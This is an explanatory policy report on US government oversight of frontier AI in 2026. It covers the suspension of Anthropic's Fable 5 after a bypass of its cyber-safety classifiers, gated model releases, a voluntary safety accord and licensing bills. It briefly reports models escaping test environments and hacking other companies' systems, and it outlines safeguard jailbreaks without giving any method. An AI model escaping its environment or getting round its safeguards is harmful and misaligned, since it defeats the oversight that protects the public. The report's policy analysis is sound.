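Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that it found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote working attack code for many.

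Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. For flaws still awaiting repair, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. If Anthropic later released the details, anyone could use the hash to confirm that they matched what it had held in April.

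Anthropic later wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of security work. The head start gave defenders time for those steps. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. The company was also discussing the model with US officials.

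The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-leader of his science and technology council, was less enthusiastic. He complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and frightened everyone with talk of a cyber weapon, but conceded that there was "some truth to it". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that Mythos also prompted White House officials to draft an executive order (Mitchell, 2026).

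### What the June order set up

Trump signed that order on 2 June. The text published by the White House gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, 60 days to build a review process.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and others. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, in which a new model would go through these steps:

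1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The order places the 30-day period before a model's release to partners, although news reports often described it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. If a developer had a model ready on 1 September, officials could examine it until 1 October, and the public might still wait weeks or months after that.

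A company could calculate in advance whether a model would cross Biden's computing threshold. It can't do that with a classified threshold, though the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA most and makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), two law scholars warned that a secret benchmark and a say in choosing trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others, and that firms not chosen might be less prepared for new attacks. They still thought the benefits outweighed these risks. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,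 the administration denied any intention to favor particular companies.

Much of the order concerned cyber defence. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government wanted these users to get the most capable models sooner than the market might have provided them.

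Section 3(c), the clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and a third provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Section 3(c) would therefore be little help to a company facing a licence requirement under another law, as Anthropic was ten days later.

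### Why 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. The draft's section on frontier models, which PPC Land (2026) quotes at length, was largely the same as the final one, including the ban on licensing, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

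AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome in a fast-moving industry, according to people cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some also worried that a long review could stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that ran their own safety tests. Sacks called the president on the morning of the ceremony and reportedly argued that a voluntary system could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead. PPC Land lists Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI among the supporters. Trump told reporters that his own reason was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China and "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

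*Trump signs narrower executive order on AI oversight after industry objections* (2026) reports that industry insiders had wanted something closer to two weeks, so the compromise of 30 days was nearer to their figure than to the draft's. On the other side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

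Staffing was another problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at any time with 90-day reviews, or two with 30-day reviews. The shorter window gives testers less time with each model but doesn't reduce the number they have to examine in a year.

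The dispute was more about expectations than law. Both versions said "up to", so a company could have offered the government a week, or nothing, under either. Opponents worried that officials would come to expect the voluntary maximum from every company, and by the end of June that worry looked reasonable.

### The launch of Fable 5 and the letter of 12 June

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, on 9 June, it released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block the dangerous cyber abilities while leaving the rest of the model usable.

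The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering requests that look like harmful cyber work. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless. A programmer with an innocent question would sometimes be refused, but an attacker whose request narrowly got past the classifiers would usually still get only harmless help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

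Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the government. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". In a series of calls on Friday 12 June, they urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to unnamed officials in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

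Anthropic said it received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary (News Times, 2026). That night Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

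### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

The letter covered people abroad and, through the rule on deemed exports, foreign persons inside the United States. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

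Blocking users abroad is fairly easy, at least roughly, because internet addresses indicate the country. Identifying foreign nationals inside the country is harder because an email address and a payment card don't show citizenship, and it is harder still when the customer is a business. Suppose a firm in Ohio has 200 engineers, 15 of them on temporary visas, and all of them use a programming tool that contacts Anthropic with one shared key. Anthropic can see that a request came from the firm, but not which engineer made it. The firm may also have automated programs that send work to the model with no person involved at that moment. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that even such indirect use could count as a deemed export.

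Commerce's order took effect immediately. To keep serving Americans lawfully, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to sort its staff by nationality and block some of them. Anthropic could either cut off Americans, which the order did not require, or risk penalties for each mistake.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, so any who worked on the safeguards could no longer test fixes on the model that needed them.

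### What had the bypass shown?

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about both the facts and the remedy, and the table sets out their accounts. The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials quoted by Politico and in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's comes from its two public statements and from people close to the company.

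| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass released | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work, nothing specific to Mythos |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings, which the NSA reviewed | Weaker models from three companies could do the same |
| Warning before the order | Officials begged for hours for cooperation | A first call with no details and 90 minutes to withdraw the model |
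| The company's response | It brushed off the concerns | It replied within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |

Anthropic's main objection concerns marginal risk. It reported that less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write it too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave users nothing they could not already get from other models.

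These results come from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, but they have some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models present. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. Nearly 80 security executives and experts argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

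Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but its account doesn't describe the direct test, which would be to use the bypass on tasks that only Mythos can do. A demonstration on problems that weak models can solve doesn't show how much a bypass would help with harder ones. The officials published no evidence that the bypass had exposed Mythos-level abilities.

The government also had a reason that didn't depend on this particular bypass. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Fable 5 was Mythos behind a set of safeguards, and one hole in them might mean others. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities,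 though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Given that risk, a few weeks for urgent repairs could be worth having. But a ban on foreigners was an odd way to get them, since as written it would have let an American criminal keep using the model while a British hospital lost it. It became a general pause only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones.

Anthropic also warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would halt, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's letter stated no standard, so it was unclear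 whether officials had applied the one Anthropic warned against.

The security researcher Peter Girnus criticized Anthropic, saying that a firm that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him and also reports the suspicion that the administration was punishing the company. The two had been in open conflict since February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, including autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. No published evidence establishes whether, or how much, that dispute influenced the order.

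### The partial return and the lifting

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so the approved organisations did not have to exclude anyone by nationality. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

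Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards was back in use before the version built to be safe for the public. That makes sense if the government trusted known users more than it trusted classifiers, which is the idea behind gated releases.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly nineteen days after the letter. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is in tension with an order signed four weeks earlier that explicitly created no approval requirement.

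The announcement listed no formal conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. What Anthropic did and promised is clearer:

- It trained a new classifier against the reported bypass. By its own measurement this blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work, which the older Opus 4.8 then takes over.
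- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It will report serious jailbreaks to officials quickly, share its fixes for testing and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.
- It will set aside computing power for government tests and joint research.

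Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Fortune (2026) interpreted the promises as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another delay. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That claim comes from Anthropic alone, but if it is accurate, government specialists thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had found inadequate. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing, however, so both assessments could be right.

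Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first is the same as marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two. With a shared scale, officials and the company could still have disputed the score, but both sides would have known what evidence they needed.

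Access to Mythos 5 remained restricted after the controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which additional U.S. and foreign Glasswing partners could use it.

### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making machines to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

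The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS, the department's export office, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about that risk. But section 744.22 is a weak basis for a ban that also covered Canadians, because it concerns the military intelligence services of only a few countries.

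It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it. The only published American control on model weights had ended in May 2025, when the same administration scrapped the Biden rule.

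The government's best reply would probably involve distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then access to the model gives away its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat the release of ordinary finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the two scholars who had defended the draft order, suggested another argument, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item, but the letter named only the models.

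Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested those models to the same standard, and whether it had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

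Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no review by other departments because letters of this kind don't require one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", but when pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

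### GPT-5.6 and twenty customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced three new models: GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and at the government's request it limited all three to a small group of trusted partners. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, none publicly named, and describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI says only that their participation "has been shared with the government".

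No law compelled OpenAI to agree, and the framework for voluntary reviews was still unfinished. But a request from Lutnick's office was hard to refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Lutnick about the release two days earlier, while Lutnick's letter was keeping a competitor's best public model off the market.

OpenAI's test results give some support to caution. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing attack code while producing about a third as much text. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working one on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the company's highest category of cyber danger. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break the safeguards. These are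 the company's own figures, and they don't explain why the limit also covered Luna, a fast, low-cost model, though OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber skills for all three models.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the same announcement. It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the quickest way to a general release within weeks, while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

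### How voluntary was it?

The administration's defenders presented the Anthropic directive as an exception the company had brought on itself. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort". Sacks, who had fought the 90-day review because it might turn into licensing, supported the directive. He thought the problem was serious but easy for Anthropic to resolve. Several people told Fox Business that officials had made clear beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. By this account, the government asked for cooperation, did not get enough, and used the one strong power it had. The dispute was settled and both models were back in under three weeks, which gives the argument some weight.

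Critics objected most to the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, complained after the GPT-5.6 announcement that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". In an essay summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to remove the best models from all foreign users overnight had made its programme for exporting American AI irrelevant. Politicians in Europe drew a similar lesson.

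These objections hold even if the officials were right about the danger. Another developer with a similar model could not have learned from either case what test it had to pass, who would judge it, or how long a pause might last. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, had warned in an article that month that without an orderly process the government would respond to a cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure. The signed order gave agencies 60 days to build that process, but Fable 5 appeared one week into that period.

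At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. A developer could still decline the voluntary review, but it now risked receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

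## The United States, July to December 2026: government-chosen customers, secret tests and licensing bills

By July 2026 an American developer could legally refuse a government review of its newest model, but after the June order against Anthropic it had good reason to accept one. Over the next five months the Trump administration built on this informal system. Officials reportedly began choosing the first customers for new models, wrote unpublished testing rules, and got six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. Members of Congress meanwhile drafted bills that would write government control of frontier models into law, in one case through licensing.

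### Who chooses the first customers

Until the summer, developers mostly chose who got access to a gated release. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In mid-July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started to dictate which companies and organisations could use the latest models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One person told CNBC that future rollouts would need the government's explicit approval of the partners.

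A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies took part in tests and meetings voluntarily and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can keep the formal right to decide and still do what officials ask, as OpenAI did in June when it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. But CNBC's sources described an arrangement more permanent than a single request, and few people have confirmed it.

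The list matters most to firms left off it. Suppose two rival security companies want a new model in September, and only one gets it before the general release in December. For three months, that company can offer its clients a better search for software flaws. The other company could try to negotiate if the developer had made the choice, but if officials made it by secret criteria, the company might never learn why it was excluded.

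CNBC's report came out as the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called that "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules if American companies slowed themselves down. Sacks had supported the June order against Anthropic, so he was not against every restriction. His objection has some force against long waits for general release, because an American firm left off the list for the best American model can download Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published later that month.

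### What Gold Eagle does

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, a software-flaw clearinghouse like the one the June order had told the Treasury to form. It pools reports of flaws from government and industry, uses frontier AI to rank them, and coordinates repairs across critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, *Gold Eagle*, 2026). The White House, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with open-source software groups and infrastructure companies that the government did not name.

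Ranking and coordination are useful because AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose a bank, a hospital supplier and a federal agency each use a new model and find the same hole in a free program that all three rely on. With a clearinghouse, the program's few maintainers get one report marked urgent instead of three that are perhaps mixed in with hundreds about trivial faults. Other users of the program can also prepare to install the repair.

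One person told CNBC that the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models, although none of this requires officials to choose a model's customers. There is a practical case for combining the two jobs, since officials who know which power companies run a vulnerable program can judge who needs a new model first. But it would also concentrate a lot of power, because the same officials would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal, and would decide who gets the best tools for finding more. Stanciuc found the launch "light on how it actually works", so it is unclear what would prevent abuse.

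### The unpublished test framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review of new models. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. The order, which is public, outlines a classified test of cyber abilities, up to 30 days of government access, and a joint choice of trusted partners. The framework presumably adds details, such as how officials run the tests and what they ask of a developer whose model crosses the threshold.

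Protect Democracy, an American non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to get it. The government released 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The pages did show that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said the lawsuit would continue.

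Some secrecy about the test itself is reasonable, but the government could reveal, without helping an attacker, how long each stage lasts, who makes the decision, how officials choose partners and how a developer can object.

Secrecy also affects competition, because the large developers that negotiate with the White House probably know most of the terms. A start-up about to train its first frontier model would have to plan its launch without knowing them, or ask officials, who might not answer fully.

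### Can a company refuse?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the process "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. It argues that Trump, without explicit authority from Congress, has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. The newsletter Transformer, which favours stronger regulation and has less reason to object, came to a similar view in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require official approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

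A company that refuses the review breaks no law, but it risks an export order like the one in June, as the head of the Commerce Department's export office had told Congress in July. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to earn $10 million a day from a new model, and a review would delay the launch by 30 days. Cooperating would cost it $300 million. If it refused and received an order lasting 19 days, about as long as Anthropic's, it would lose $190 million, so refusing would be the better choice even if an order were certain.

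But the developer can't know that the order will last 19 days. If it fears a 120-day shutdown, which would cost $1.2 billion, even a 25 percent chance of an order makes refusal as expensive as the review. Customers might also leave for good, and breaking the order could bring criminal penalties. Much of the pressure therefore comes from the lack of a limit on how long an order can last.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving government testers access to their models long before the June order, and companies sometimes hold models back for their own reasons. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. A late release or a short list of customers is therefore weak evidence of government pressure. The export power may also be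 weaker than it looks, because Commerce withdrew the June order before any court had ruled on it.

The process is legally voluntary, but any company with foreign customers or staff would find it hard to refuse, including every large American developer. In one respect it is worse for them than a licensing law, which would normally contain a written standard, a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court.

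### Escaped models and the September accord

The June order addressed people who might use a model to break into computers, but by September much of the alarm in Washington was about models that had broken into computers on their own. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, later complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Some of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models, so a list of approved customers would not have prevented them.

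On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, which is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition cited these incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. It called for binding government safety standards and independent audits of advanced models, and asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

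Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to many frontier models through their cloud services, were not among the signers. Each company promised to:

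- set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work;
- create a committee of its board of directors to review the auditors' reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn the four steps into law. On the same day as the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails", although his Commerce Department had shut down public access to two models in June.

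Experts who spoke to Rugaber and colleagues disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation because everyone else bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

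Several of the companies were already doing some of what they promised, but the accord covers a danger that the June order largely did not. The four steps concern how a company controls its own models and could in principle detect a dangerous model before any customer has it. They don't give the government a say in who may use a model.

### The SI Force and its December deadline

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (SI Force) to lead the White House's work on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the group, and its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

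The SI Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At its first meeting, it told developers to report incidents in which models behaved badly. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but named no penalty.

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the SI Force had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

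| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that checks compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company must therefore hire an auditor by 31 December, but the audit need not have begun by then and has no deadline for completion. The company's own minimum standards are due a month later, so the auditor may start work before there is anything to measure against.

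Financial audits have a similar weakness, since the audited company pays the auditor. But financial auditors apply accounting rules that the company did not write, and they can face lawsuits or lose their licence for a dishonest report. Under the accord, each developer writes the standards, hires the auditor and decides what to do about the findings. An audit could still embarrass a board into acting, especially if the company published the results.

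The government's own testers also had a problem with independence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that officials had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, previously called CAISI and now CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could speed up decisions in an emergency, but it could also make it harder for testers to tell political superiors that a model they want to stop is safe, or that one they want to promote is dangerous. According to Anthropic, such a disagreement had arisen in June, when the centre's researchers praised safeguards that the Commerce Secretary considered inadequate.

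### Bills for a legal power to block

Several members of Congress wanted to replace these arrangements with law. Members proposed a "kill switch" bill in July. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for 45 days of access to a model, compared with the 30 days allowed by the June order.

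By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table includes two versions of the FRONTIER Act because its sponsors changed it considerably after July.

| Bill | Trigger | Who tests | Who decides | Power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
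| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Commerce Secretary | Temporary orders of 45 or 90 days | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | Yes, but no binding safety standards | Stricter laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Use of a model inside or outside the company | Government staff placed in the company | Commerce Secretary | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stricter laws survive |
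| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Private verifiers | Commerce Department | No release without approval | Stricter laws survive |

#### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first version of the bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains each part. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

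Duties increase with a company's size. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the day of release. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must hire a private verifier to assess their safeguards continuously. A company with $12 billion in AI spending but only $3 billion in revenue would not need a verifier, though its models could be just as dangerous.

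The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm has to come about through help with a weapon or cyberattack that is not otherwise publicly available, through serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or through its escape from human control. Blocking a model would then go through these steps:

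1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a warning.
2. On a preliminary judgement, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. For a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding. The order expires after 90 days, and renewal requires a new finding.
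4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Every order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost up to $10 million each per day.

Under these rules, Lutnick could have used a 45-day provisional order to stop Fable 5 in June about as fast as he did, and for longer, but he would have had to explain why. The dispute would then have been about marginal risk, since Anthropic maintained that eight other models could do what the reported bypass had made Fable 5 do. If that was right, the bypass gave attackers no help that was "not otherwise publicly available", and the order should have failed at the hearing. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.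 Officials might have avoided this limit by giving a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign army would get the technology.

The bill's test for adequate safeguards requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to apply because someone has to compare benefits such as faster drug research with risks such as a small chance of 50 deaths. The test also allows a more useful model to carry more risk.

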